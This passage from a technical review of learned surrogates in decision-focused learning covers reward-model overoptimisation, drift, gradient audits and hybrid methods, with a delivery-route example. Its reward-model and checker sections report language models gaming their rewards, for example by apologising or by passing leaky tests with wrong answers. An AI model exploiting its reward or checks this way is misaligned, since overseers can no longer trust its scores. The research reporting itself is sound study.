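Jia and colleagues trained their surrogate before fine-tuning, then alternated between updating the generator and refitting the surrogate. On ImageReward, a score from a model of human preferences, their two-step generator went from 0.78 to 1.00, while a version of PPO reached 0.83. ImageReward is differentiable, so they also trained on its real gradient, and the surrogate did better. They attribute this partly to the surrogate's robustness to noise in the reward.

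### Cost, coefficients or dynamics

The surrogates so far estimate the cost or reward of an output, except for the design method that predicts a simulator's response. A team can also model the unknown numbers that a solver needs, or how the environment changes over time. What the team models determines how much it has to relearn when something changes.

| What the model learns | For the van | How a team uses it | A change it survives |
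|---|---|---|---|
| Final cost | Minutes lost for a given set of predictions | Backpropagates through it into the forecasting model | A new forecasting model |
| Cost coefficients | Travel time on each road | Gives them to the route planner | A closed road or a new delivery address |
| Dynamics | Traffic an hour from now, given traffic now and the vans sent out | Simulates several hours and adds up the cost | A new cost, such as a fine for late delivery |

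Prediction-focused learning fits a model of cost coefficients without passing gradients through the planner. The coefficients need not be real quantities. Zharmagambetov and colleagues describe SurCo, which learns artificial linear costs so that a fast linear solver finds good solutions to a nonlinear problem. The "surrogate" in SurCo refers to these artificial costs, not to an estimate of the final cost.

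Liu also lists the option of training a neural network to imitate the solver. This saves solver time, but the network's errors enter the training objective.

A dynamics model, or world model, is useful when decisions affect later states. If a company sends twenty vans down one street, it slows its own deliveries an hour later. A model of the final cost of each route would miss this unless its inputs included the earlier decisions. Rolling a dynamics model forward feeds each predicted state back in as the next input, so errors can accumulate.

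*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models* (2026) describes two ways to build a surrogate. The first is to train it separately, pretrain a policy on it, and then fine-tune the policy in the real simulator. The second is to train a policy in the real simulator first and fit the surrogate to the recorded runs, so that retraining takes little compute if the reward later changes.

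*Sounding the Black Box* (2026) lists related methods for a network embedded in a physics simulator that only runs forwards. These include neural emulators that learn during training. Another method learns only the backward pass, which supplies approximate derivatives.

Some multi-step problems allow a model of the final cost after all. Zhang, Wang and Manchester (2026), in *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN*, fit a surrogate to the cost of a whole sequence of control inputs u. It builds on an earlier design for inputs of fixed length, with the form

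S(u) = |g(u)|²

where g is an invertible network that neither stretches nor shrinks distances by more than fixed factors. The surrogate is lowest where g(u) = 0, and gradient descent reaches that point from any start. This is less restrictive than requiring S to be convex.

### What a surrogate saves, and when

A learned surrogate saves solver calls because, once it is fitted, the main model can take hundreds of training steps without another call. LANCER used about ten calls per training example in its shortest-path experiments, while the policy gradient of Silvestri and colleagues needed 83 per example, one in each training pass, on a 50-item knapsack problem. The problems differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. If the solver is fast, taking a millisecond per call for example, fitting the surrogate may take longer than the calls it replaces.

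A surrogate's gradients are also less noisy. Roads that no sensible route uses add noise to the policy gradient, but a surrogate returns a separate derivative for each road and, with enough data, can learn that the derivatives for those roads are close to zero. The data has to include predictions that change the decision, and the surrogate has to be flexible enough to fit their effect. Any error in the fit biases the gradient, and larger training batches cannot average that bias away.

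Old data remains usable because a record such as "a prediction of 18 cost 30 minutes" doesn't depend on which model made the prediction. Jia and colleagues compare their surrogate to the value functions of reinforcement learning, which can also learn from data that another policy generated. However, if roadworks make route A ten minutes slower, or the team changes the solver's constraints, the same prediction may lead to a different cost, and a surrogate fitted to the old records would then be inaccurate.

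## Test the surrogate, above all where conditions change

A learned surrogate can mislead training in four ways. It may have the wrong shape, or training may push the model towards outputs for which the surrogate has no data. The real costs may also change after the surrogate is fitted, and small errors may build up over a long sequence of steps.

### A fitted shape with the wrong minimum

Silvestri and colleagues give an example where LODL, which fits a separate convex loss to each training example, settles on the wrong prediction however much data it has. For one input, the unknown quantity y lies between 1 and 2 half the time and between 5 and 6 the other half, so the model has to make one prediction for both cases. The regret curve has the same shape in both cases but is shifted by 4.

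Suppose the regret is 0 when the prediction lies in the right interval, 10 when it is too low and 4 when it is too high.

| Prediction | Regret if y is between 1 and 2 | Regret if y is between 5 and 6 | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The best prediction is 5.5. LODL fits one bowl-shaped loss around 1.5 and another around 5.5. The two are equally steep, so their average is lowest halfway between them, at 3.5, which is the worst prediction in the table.

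The policy gradient uses the real regret, including the parts far from either minimum, so it leads to a prediction near 5.5 when the smoothing width σ is small. With these numbers, the best mean is 5.5 + 0.92σ². That is 5.7 at a width of 0.5 but 9.2 at a width of 2, which is far outside the good range.

Averaging equally steep bowls does no harm when the objective is linear and the constraints are known, because the average outcome is then the right prediction. In other problems, a team can check for this error on inputs that have several recorded outcomes, by measuring the average real cost at the surrogate's preferred prediction and at a few others. In this example, comparing 3.5 with either of the other predictions is enough to reveal it.

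### When training moves beyond the data

A surrogate is most accurate near the outputs used to fit it, but training searches for outputs with a low estimated cost, which may be far from those. If its estimates for a thousand routes are each off by a few minutes at random, the lowest estimate is probably too low.

Plotzki and Peitz (2026), in *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, measured the effect in a fluid-control problem. A fluid layer heated from below and cooled from above circulates in cells that carry heat upwards. The policy sets 12 heaters along the bottom to reduce the Nusselt number, the ratio of total heat flow to the heat flow from conduction alone. The surrogate is a dynamics model that predicts the fluid's next state about 26 times as fast as the numerical solver. They trained policies with PPO in different environments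 and tested them all in the solver.

| Training environment | Nusselt number in the solver | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate fitted to random heating | 3.31 | 6 min |
| Surrogate refitted as the policy improved | 2.97 | 17 min |
| The solver itself | 2.74 | 4 h 11 min |
| No control | 4.00 | – |

Good policies merge four circulating cells into two, which random heating rarely does. The first surrogate therefore couldn't predict two-cell flows, and training on it stopped making progress. The refitted surrogate could predict them but was less accurate on the four-cell flow that starts every run. Plotzki and Peitz suggest that it had overfitted to the policy's own actions.

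The training times seem to leave out the time spent building the surrogates. The random-heating data consisted of 3,300 runs of 400 steps, or 1.32 million solver steps, while training directly in the solver took 400,000. A surrogate like this saves time only if the data already exists or several policies can share it.

PPO is a policy-gradient method, and here it used costs from the surrogate. A score-function gradient therefore does not protect against a bad surrogate when that surrogate supplies the costs.

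### Reward models

The best-known cases of this failure come from language models. When the cost is a human judgement, developers usually fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model on the reward model's scores, often with PPO. The reward model is a learned surrogate, even though the training doesn't backpropagate through it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that as training continues, the reward model's score typically keeps rising, while the true quality of the answers first improves and then declines. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward comes from grading answers against a written rubric. On hard medical questions unlike the training questions, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% while the score used for training rose to 72%.

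An inaccurate reward model doesn't always cause this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so its error is harmless. An error does harm when it favours something the language model can learn to produce more often. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model learned to apologise, its scores rose, and training eventually collapsed.

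*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, with rule-based rewards instead of a reward model. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against test cases, and a second reward checked the format. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the policy gradient compared their rewards with one another. According to DeepSeek-AI, reward models are prone to exploitation in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the training process.

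DeepSeek-AI also ran into this problem when it trained with a reward model for helpfulness. The reward rose while the language model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek-AI still used reward models for general questions in the final version, because there is no simple rule for judging a helpful answer, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage.

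### Exact checkers make mistakes too

A rule-based checker can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

Random errors mostly slow learning. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the average reward is 0.1 for a wrong answer and 0.8 for a right one. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so once the baseline removes the part common to both, the average gradient is 30% smaller but points the same way. In one experiment that the review covers, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered final accuracy on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But some models tolerate less noise, and one collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped.

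Systematic errors can do far more damage because the policy can learn to trigger them. In a test on arithmetic problems, researchers made the checker wrongly reward answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

Real test suites have systematic errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) explains that a suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, so repeated sampling doesn't average the error out. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the attack found a repair that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests. A checker can also become less accurate as the policy improves. One checker without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a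 stronger one.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) proposes testing the checker before training starts. A program generates many tricky wrong answers, such as incomplete ones, and runs them through both the checker and a stricter version. The disagreements show which wrong answers training would reward. In Ray's tests, the stricter checkers removed the measured false acceptances, but one did so by accepting fewer formats, and a checker that is too strict will reject more correct answers.

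### When the costs change after the fit

So far, the cost of any given output has stayed the same and only the model has changed. Now suppose that the cost itself changes. In the two-route example, route B takes 20 minutes and the planner picks route A whenever its predicted time is below 20. Suppose that route A really takes 16 minutes when a team fits the surrogate. The surrogate's average cost, with a smoothing width of 2, is

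20 − 4 × Φ((20 − μ)/2)

At a prediction of 18, its slope is +0.48, so gradient descent lowers the prediction. This makes the planner choose A more often, as it should.

Then roadworks close part of route A, and the trip takes 30 minutes. The true slope is now −1.21, as in the original example, but the surrogate still gives +0.48, so training on it lowers the prediction further. When the prediction reaches 16, the surrogate's estimate of the average cost has fallen from 16.6 minutes to 16.1, while the real average has risen from 28.4 to 29.8.

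A policy gradient that uses newly measured costs has the right sign on average as soon as the road closes. This is the main argument for preferring it when conditions change, but comparing it with a surrogate that is never updated is unfair.

### Refitting, and what to do with old records

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested refitting on reward models. They used a large reward model in place of human judges so they could measure the true score, and trained a small language model on the scores of much smaller reward models. In each of four rounds, the language model wrote new answers, the large reward model compared them, and the researchers refitted the small reward model.

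After a single round, the true score fell below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point, but it stayed positive when the surrogate was refitted. The gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting the language model from its original state in each round was the most reliable approach, because models that had over-optimised often failed to recover.

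Refitting on the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones. This makes sense because the judge's preferences never changed, so comparisons from the first round were still correct in the fourth.

After a road closure, however, keeping the old records slows the correction. Suppose the data contains 1,000 trips on route A at 16 minutes each. A surrogate fitted to both old and new trips estimates roughly their average. The gradient changes sign only when that average passes 20 minutes, which takes more than 400 new trips at 30 minutes. If the team discards the old records, a single new trip corrects the sign.

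The team therefore needs to know why the surrogate is wrong. If the model has moved to new outputs, the team should add data and keep the old records. If the costs have changed, it should drop the old records or give them less weight. It could also add an input for whether the road is open, which would keep both sets of records useful, but this only works for changes that someone has thought to record.

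### What the policy gradient needs

The policy gradient depends on up-to-date costs just as much as the surrogate does. If the team measures costs in a traffic simulator where route A still takes 16 minutes, the policy gradient averages +0.48 too. A solver that uses yesterday's road times has the same problem.

Noise can also make policy-gradient training slow to adapt. With a learning rate of 0.1, even the exact gradient needs 13 steps to raise the prediction from 18 to above 20. As calculated earlier, about 12 draws per step keep the standard error to half the size of the gradient, so the correction takes roughly 156 cost evaluations. A solver with up-to-date road times can supply these in seconds. But if each evaluation is a real trip and the company makes 20 trips a day, the correction takes about eight days, longer than a week-long closure would last. A larger learning rate would speed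 this up but make the steps noisier.

A surrogate that models travel times directly may adapt faster than the policy gradient. Once a single trip shows that route A now takes 30 minutes, the planner can use that number the next day. A policy-gradient update from the same trip moves the prediction only a little.

### Online decision-focused learning

*Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for a setting where the relation between inputs and costs may change from round to round in almost any way. In each round, the model predicts the cost of each option from the current inputs, and a solver picks the option with the lowest predicted cost. The true costs of all the options then become known, and the model updates before the next round.

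They measure performance with two kinds of regret, summed over all rounds. Static regret compares the total cost with that of the best single set of model parameters, chosen in hindsight. Dynamic regret compares it with the cost of using the best parameters for each round, which is a much harder standard when conditions change.

Both algorithms smooth the solver by adding a term to its objective, much like the quadratic term described earlier, and then backpropagate through the smoothed solver. Neither uses a policy gradient or a learned surrogate. The first algorithm refits the model to all past rounds, with random noise added to the loss. Its average static regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds.

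The second algorithm uses only the latest round. It finds parameters that nearly minimise that round's smoothed cost, picks a random point between them and the current parameters, and takes a step using the gradient at that point. Apart from constants and the error in finding the near-minimum, its average dynamic regret is at most proportional to

((1 + P)/T)^(1/4)

where P is the total distance that the near-minimum moves over all the rounds. If it never moves, this factor is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds. If it moves by 0.01 per round, the factor is 0.32 after 10,000 rounds and still 0.32 after a million. Under steady drift, then, the guarantee doesn't improve with time. Halving the factor requires the drift to be sixteen times slower.

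Capitaine and colleagues tested the algorithms on a simple version of the knapsack problem, picking the cheapest of several items in each of 5,000 rounds. A linear model had to predict costs that were highly nonlinear in the inputs. Both algorithms made less accurate predictions than online versions of SPO+ and prediction-focused learning, but had lower average costs.

However, the test gives little evidence about tracking a lasting change. In each round, the parameters that generated the costs were an average of a fixed value and a new random one, so the relation varied around a fixed centre without drifting away from it. A road closure is different because the old relation doesn't come back the next day. The true costs of all the items were also available after every round, but a company that only times its own vans would not have them.

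A literature search found no experiment that trains the same model with both a policy gradient and a learned surrogate while costs drift, although one may exist. The evidence for either method under drift is therefore limited to indirect evidence and small examples like the road closure.

### Errors that build up over many steps

In a dynamics surrogate, a small error in one step can grow into a large one later. Suppose an extra van adds one minute of delay to a street, and this delay shrinks by 10% at each time step. If it shrinks by only 5% in the surrogate, the surrogate's estimate is about 6% too high after one step. After 20 steps, the real delay is 0.12 minutes and the estimate is 0.36, about three times as much.

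If the system oscillates, the gradient can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a flow moves through 10 degrees of its cycle per step and the surrogate moves it through 11. The one-step predictions are nearly right, but after 180 steps the surrogate is half a cycle ahead of the real flow. An early push that raises the real value at that step will then lower the value the surrogate predicts.

Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, note that gradients computed through long chains of derivatives are especially unreliable in chaotic systems, where they have high variance and may point in directions that don't reduce the real cost. Kong and Fresca therefore keep their simulated sequences short. A policy gradient can avoid compounding model errors by using the measured total cost of a real run, but every extra random action adds noise to its estimate.

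### Check the cost, then the gradient

The simplest check is to compare the surrogate's estimates with measured costs that were not used to fit it. The measurements should be recent and come from the current model's outputs. A random sample held out from the original records won't include a closure that happened later or an output that the earlier model never produced.

A surrogate can do well on a held-out test of the cost and still mislead training, because training uses only the surrogate's slope. The table below continues the example, where the surrogate was fitted when route A took 16 minutes and the prediction is 18 minutes.

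| Change since the fit | Error in the estimated average cost | Surrogate's gradient | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading takes 10 minutes longer on every trip | 10.0 minutes | +0.48 | +0.48 |
| Route A takes 19 minutes | 2.5 minutes | +0.48 | +0.12 |
| Route A takes 21 minutes | 4.2 minutes | +0.48 | −0.12 |
| Route A takes 30 minutes | 11.8 minutes | +0.48 | −1.21 |

The longer loading time causes a large cost error but no gradient error, since it affects both routes equally. The third change causes less than half as much cost error but gives the gradient the wrong sign.

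A high correlation between estimated and measured costs doesn't guarantee a good surrogate either. Suppose trip lengths vary with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, while the choice of route changes the time by only about a minute. A surrogate that has learned only the length of each trip will have a correlation of 0.999 with the real cost but contain no information about which route to choose.

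Kong and Fresca found a similar gap in practice. One of their surrogates, for the flow around three rotating cylinders, predicted the objective with a correlation of 0.9996, but its gradient had a correlation of only 0.459 with the measured one. They therefore audit the gradient before using it:

1. Set aside some states of the system before fitting the surrogate.
2. For each of these states, measure the gradient in the solver by raising and then lowering each control setting slightly.
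3. Compute the surrogate's gradient at the same points by backpropagation.
4. Accept the surrogate only if the correlation between the two gradients is at least 0.7, their signs agree at least 70% of the time, and the median correlation for individual controls is at least 0.5.

They chose the thresholds by judgement, but fixed them before running each audit. Geometry partly justifies the thresholds. A small step down the surrogate's gradient lowers the real cost whenever the angle between that gradient and the true one is less than 90 degrees. If the cosine of the angle is 0.7, theory guarantees about half (0.7²) the decrease that the true gradient would. The size of the surrogate's gradient matters less, because changing the learning rate can correct for it.

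### Auditing a cost that jumps

This audit works poorly for a route planner because a gradient measured one input at a time is usually zero, and measuring it for ten thousand roads takes too many solver runs. It is easier to test the step that training is about to take. The team adds the same random noise to the predictions before and after the step, runs the planner on both, and compares the average costs.

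After the closure, following the surrogate's gradient lowers its prediction from 18 minutes towards 17. Out of 100 noise draws, about 9 make the planner switch from route B to route A, which adds 10 minutes each time, and none make it switch the other way. The real average rises by about 0.9 minutes, while the surrogate predicts a fall of about 0.4. This test takes 200 planner runs, however many roads there are.

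The test needs the current travel times for both routes. If the team can only time its own vans, it can use noisy predictions on real trips and compute the score-function gradient instead. With the mean cost as a baseline, 24 trips give a standard error of about 0.5. The true gradient is −1.21, so the estimate will have the wrong sign less than 1% of the time. Detecting that the surrogate is wrong therefore takes far fewer trips than retraining the model with the policy gradient.

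### How far a passed audit can be trusted

An audit's results hold only near the points tested. One of Kong and Fresca's surrogates passed at a fixed control setting but failed near the settings the trained controller used. Another had a gradient correlation of 0.996, yet training a policy through it without further safeguards made the objective 0.52% worse than no control. It therefore makes sense to repeat the audit during training, as the outputs move, and again on the final model.

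Shen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Updates Improve Decisions?*, explains why partial agreement between the surrogate's gradient and the true gradient is not always enough. Unless the two point in exactly the same direction, some small step will lower the surrogate's cost estimate without lowering the real cost. Training won't necessarily take that step, so it helps to check the steps it does take.

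Shen also bounds the effect of many steps. The mismatch between the gradients adds up, together with an error from the curvature of the two losses. A lower surrogate loss guarantees a lower real cost only if the improvement, after suitable rescaling, is larger than this total. In an experiment on a language model, Shen corrupted the training signal, which changed the cosine between the two gradients from 0.074 to −0.605. Updates that would harm the real objective then appeared in all five runs. The cosine was already close to zero before the corruption, so even an ordinary training loss may agree only weakly with the final goal.

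### Decide whether a change matters

Measuring costs and gradients takes solver time, so a team may prefer to monitor the data and run an audit only after the data changes. Standard shift tests check whether recent data is distributed differently from older data. Liu warns that common measures of the distance between distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance, are not directly suited to decision problems. A large shift may not change the best decision, and a small one may reverse it.

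*Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) proposes a test of whether a decision is still good enough. In their example, if demand for police grows evenly across a city, the old district boundaries remain the best ones, even though a test for changes in the data would detect the growth. If the same demand moves from one area to another, the boundaries may need to change.

Their method, RADAR, first works out which trade-offs would make the old decision optimal, in case nobody wrote them down. It then splits the recent data in two. It uses one half to find the best new decision and the other half to measure how much worse the old decision is. Using separate halves prevents the new decision from looking better merely because it was fitted to the data used for the comparison. The test recommends a new decision if

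√m × (average gap − τ)/s > 1.645

where m is the number of observations in the second half, s is the standard deviation of the gaps, and τ is the largest loss that the team will tolerate. The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the true gap is exactly τ.

Suppose a company has always used route A and has 50 recent days of travel times for both routes. The first 25 days suggest that B is now faster. On the other 25 days, A is slower than B by an average of 3 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the company tolerates a loss of 1 minute. The test statistic is √25 × (3 − 1)/5 = 2, so the company should switch to B. With only 9 days in the second half, it would be √9 × (3 − 1)/5 = 1.2, and the evidence would be too weak to justify switching.

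RADAR tests a fixed decision, whereas a forecasting model makes a different decision for each input. RADAR also needs a known form for the objective and enough data to score the alternatives. Even when a decision is adequate, the surrogate may not be. If route A slows from 16 minutes to 21, always choosing A loses only a minute, which would pass RADAR's test with a tolerance of 1, but the surrogate's gradient already has the wrong sign. A team still training on the surrogate should repeat the gradient audit on recent data, even when the decisions still look acceptable.

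## Combine measured costs with a surrogate

Training on measured costs avoids the surrogate's errors but requires more cost evaluations and gives noisy gradients. A team can combine the two by switching between them from one training example to the next, averaging their gradients, using the surrogate only to reduce noise, or using it to rank candidate decisions. These designs differ mainly in how much harm an inaccurate surrogate can do.

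### Measure the cost only where the surrogate is uncertain

Signorelli and Lombardi choose between measured costs and a surrogate for each training example. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns an estimate and a standard deviation for any input. The standard deviation is small near measured points and grows with distance.

Suppose a team has measured the regret of one trip at a predicted time of 18 minutes. If the regrets are rescaled to have a typical spread of 1, and the process treats predictions about 2 minutes apart as related, the standard deviation at a prediction ŷ is

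√(1 − e^(−(ŷ − 18)²/4))

This is 0.25 at 18.5 minutes and 0.80 at 20 minutes. With a threshold of 0.5, the training code would use the surrogate at 18.5 and measure the real cost at 20. The full procedure is:

1. Before training, measure each example's regret at a few well-spread predictions, and fit one Gaussian process per example.
2. In each pass, run the main model and compute the process's estimate and standard deviation at its prediction.
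3. If the standard deviation is below the threshold β, use the estimate as the loss and backpropagate through it.
4. Otherwise, add noise to the prediction, run the solver, store the measured regret, and use the policy-gradient loss of Silvestri and colleagues.
5. Add up the losses of both kinds and update the model. Refit the processes once 40 new measurements are available.

The processes fit the smoothed regret described earlier. The policy gradient uses the same kind of noise, so the two losses estimate the same quantity.

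Using a separate Gaussian process for each example reduces computation, because a Gaussian process compares every pair of its data points. Signorelli and Lombardi trained on 800 examples. With 40 measurements per example, a single process would need about a billion comparisons, while 800 separate ones need 1.3 million in total.

As with LODL, a measurement for one trip does not help with the others. Signorelli and Lombardi therefore offer an optional step that measures all examples at the same predictions and pools data between those with similar regrets. On a knapsack problem with unknown capacity, this sharing cut solver calls from 30 to 7 per example and left regret about the same. With unknown item values, it raised regret from 75 to 106.

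### Fewer solver calls, with mixed effects on regret

The main comparison, without sharing, used three knapsack problems with 50 items and a covering problem with 10 items and 50 sets. The table gives average regret, with solver calls per training example in brackets. For LODL and EGL, it shows the version with the lowest regret on each problem, which slightly favors them.

| Method | Unknown weights | Unknown values | Unknown capacity | Covering |
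|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for accuracy | 1.78 | 128.6 | 7.77 | 3.06 |
| Policy gradient | 1.40 (304) | 35.4 (257) | 4.30 (143) | 1.05 (359) |
| Gaussian-process hybrid | 1.04 (41) | 75.1 (42) | 3.45 (30) | 1.18 (31) |
| LANCER | 4.85 (43) | 545.1 (43) | 7.20 (31) | 3.87 (33) |
| LODL | 1.76 (250) | 127.8 (250) | 7.80 (250) | 0.75 (250) |
| EGL | 1.34 (42) | 125.5 (42) | 3.61 (32) | 1.36 (32) |
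| SPO+ | – | 13.8 (85) | – | – |

The hybrid made roughly five to twelve times fewer solver calls than the policy gradient. Its regret was lower on two problems, about the same on the covering problem, and twice as high on the one with unknown item values. Of the four problems, SPO+ can handle only that last one, where it beat every other method.

LANCER, which fits one neural network to the costs of all examples, did worse than training for accuracy on three of the four problems. It made about as many solver calls as the hybrid, so a lack of calls does not explain the gap. Signorelli and Lombardi conclude that its network often failed to approximate the real regret. They used the network design from the original LANCER paper, and one tuned to these problems might have done better.

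The hybrid's advantage grows when each solver call is slow. Signorelli and Lombardi enlarged the covering problem and limited training to 900 seconds. With 250 sets, the hybrid finished in 289 seconds with a regret of 1.55, while the policy gradient had reached 1.83 at the time limit. With 1,000 sets, the hybrid finished in 818 seconds with a regret of 1.51, against 3.54 for the policy gradient. The policy gradient had not finished training in either case, so these results only compare the methods under a time limit. In the 50-set version, which had no time limit, their regrets were similar.

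Another test increased the number of predicted values in an artificial problem where the decision is the prediction itself and the cost rises by 5 for each whole unit of distance from the true values. With 512 values, the hybrid reached a regret of 0.29, compared with 271.82 for the policy gradient. The policy gradient started with a smoothing width of 0.1, at which only about one draw in ten lands on a different cost step.

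The problem also suits the hybrid unusually well. Signorelli and Lombardi suggest that the hybrid benefits from always including the true values as a data point with zero regret. When the cost depends only on the distance from that point, minimizing a smooth surrogate with its minimum there gives the right answer directly. In a knapsack problem, many inaccurate predictions also have zero regret, so knowing that point helps less.

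### Relying less on the surrogate can help or hurt

Signorelli and Lombardi also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the initial measurements, the processes stayed uncertain for longer and training used the policy gradient more often. Solver calls rose between 2.5 and 7 times. Compared with the full version, which had sharing switched on, the regret changed as follows:

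| Problem | With initial measurements | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown weights | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| Unknown values | 106.4 | 57.8 |
| Unknown capacity | 3.52 | 5.04 |
| Covering | 1.39 | 0.67 |

Less reliance on the surrogate therefore roughly halved the regret on two problems, made no difference on one and made another worse.

A stricter threshold increased regret, even though it should also shift training towards measured costs. Lowering β from 1 to 0.01 raised regret on the covering problem from 1.18 to 5.69, which is worse than training for accuracy. With unknown item values, regret rose from 75 to 314. Signorelli and Lombardi suspect that the Gaussian processes introduce false local minima. A team should therefore choose the threshold by validation cost.

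The default threshold of 1 may also have kept the policy gradient from contributing much. In three of the four problems, the number of solver calls varied by less than 0.4 between runs, which suggests that nearly all of the calls came from the initial measurements. In the one-trip example above, the standard deviation never exceeds 1, so a threshold of 1 would never trigger a new measurement.

The threshold does not detect changes in cost either, because the standard deviation depends on the position of the measured point but not on its regret or age. If the company changes its penalty for late deliveries, the stored regrets become wrong but the standard deviation stays the same. The threshold guards against predictions that are far from the data, so a team needs a separate check for outdated data.

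### Average the two gradients

Benslimane and colleagues use both measured costs and a surrogate in every step. In their setting, the team observes only the total cost of each decision it carries out, such as the duration of a whole trip.

An auxiliary model estimates the average cost of each road from these totals. Suppose it estimates 10, 12 and 9 minutes for the three roads on a route, 31 in total, and the trip takes 34. The squared error is 9, and a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises each estimate by 0.6. One trip can't show which road was slow, but trips on overlapping routes gradually can. The true average costs minimise this error whichever policy chose the routes, so the model's target stays fixed as the policy changes.

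The policy then follows a weighted average of two gradients:

g = α × (C − b) ∇log p(ŷ) + (1 − α) × g_est

The first term is the score-function gradient, with measured cost C and baseline b. The second term, g_est, is the gradient of a decision-focused loss such as SPO+, computed with estimated road costs instead of the true ones. It is less noisy than the first term, but any error in the estimates affects it. The weight α ranges from 0, which uses only the estimated costs, to 1, which uses only the measured cost.

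Benslimane and colleagues prove that the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most

K/√T + (1 − α)² × K′ × (1 + log T)/T

where K grows with the noise in the two gradients and K′ reflects how hard the costs are to estimate. The second term is the price of using estimated costs, and it shrinks faster than the first. Four times as many rounds therefore roughly halve the bound. A small gradient means that training has levelled off, though possibly at a poor local optimum.

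This bound covers a simpler g_est, a score-function gradient that uses the estimated total cost. If g_est comes from a differentiable decision-focused loss instead, a similar bound applies to a weighted average of the real cost and that loss. The proofs assume that the auxiliary model can represent the true average costs, the policy tries enough different decisions to tell their costs apart, and α stays fixed. In the experiments, α decreased over time and the losses were not smooth enough for the theory.

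### What the mixture gained

The experiments covered four tasks, each repeated 30 times. The table shows total regret, in different units for each task. It includes the greedy method described earlier, linear Thompson sampling and OFUL. Linear Thompson sampling plans with a random draw from a distribution over plausible linear cost models. OFUL picks the decision whose cost could plausibly be lowest, so it requires a list of every possible decision.

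| Method | Choosing 2 of 15 items (10⁵) | Shortest path (10⁶) | Pricing (10⁴) | Energy scheduling (10⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function term alone | 4.00 | 1.81 | 8.55 | 16.0 |
| Estimated-cost term alone | 1.99 | 1.58 | 7.02 | 3.50 |
| Mixture | 1.68 | 1.50 | 7.00 | 3.85 |
| Greedy planning | 6.94 | 1.98 | 7.38 | 6.43 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 1.79 | 1.45 | 7.29 | 5.50 |
| OFUL | 1.70 | 1.42 | – | – |

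The score-function term alone was the worst of the three versions on every task, and on energy scheduling its regret was more than four times that of the others. The mixture had the lowest regret on item selection, with OFUL very close behind, but both linear methods beat the mixture on shortest path.

On energy scheduling, the estimated-cost term alone had slightly lower average regret than the mixture, but each did better in about half of the runs. The two methods could hardly differ much, because the mixture's α started at 0.1 and decayed to zero, leaving only the estimated-cost term.

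Measured costs helped most at the start. In item selection, the score-function term led for about the first 300 rounds, while the cost estimates were still poor, and then fell behind. The mixture gave that term a weight of 0.3 for 100 rounds and then reduced it to 0.02. In a separate test with fixed weights, α = 0.25 beat α = 0 in 25 of 30 runs on item selection, but in only 14 of 30 on shortest path.

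More detailed feedback removes most of the need for the score-function term. When Benslimane and colleagues recorded the cost of each chosen item or road separately, the estimated-cost term alone had lower average regret than the mixture on all four tasks. On pricing, even greedy planning beat both with this feedback. A delivery company whose vans log their time on each road would probably gain little from adding a policy gradient.

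### A mixture with an outdated surrogate

These results don't show which term works better under drift. The theory assumes that costs come from the same distribution in every round, and the three synthetic tasks were built that way. The energy scheduling task used historical electricity prices in date order, which may have drifted, but the experiment did not measure drift or its effect.

The roadworks example shows what could go wrong. After the closure, the surrogate's gradient is +0.48 and the true gradient is −1.21. If the surrogate isn't refitted, the mixture averages

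−1.21α + 0.48(1 − α)

which has the right sign only if α is above 0.28. At a weight of 0.05, typical of the later rounds in the experiments, the average is +0.40 and training still moves the wrong way.

Benslimane and colleagues remark that a schedule could raise α again when the cost estimate loses accuracy, but they did not test one. Their schedules shrink the auxiliary model's learning rate over time, which suits a fixed target but slows the response to a change. A rate of 1/t gives every past trip equal weight, so the estimate needs the same 400 or more new trips as in the earlier road-closure example. If each trip instead moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the new time, the estimate needs four trips.

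### Use the surrogate only to reduce noise

A team can also use a surrogate without letting its errors change the average gradient. The trick is to subtract the surrogate's estimate from the measured cost and then add back the exact average effect of the subtraction:

(C − S(a)) ∇log p(a) + sum over all options a′ of p(a′) S(a′) ∇log p(a′)

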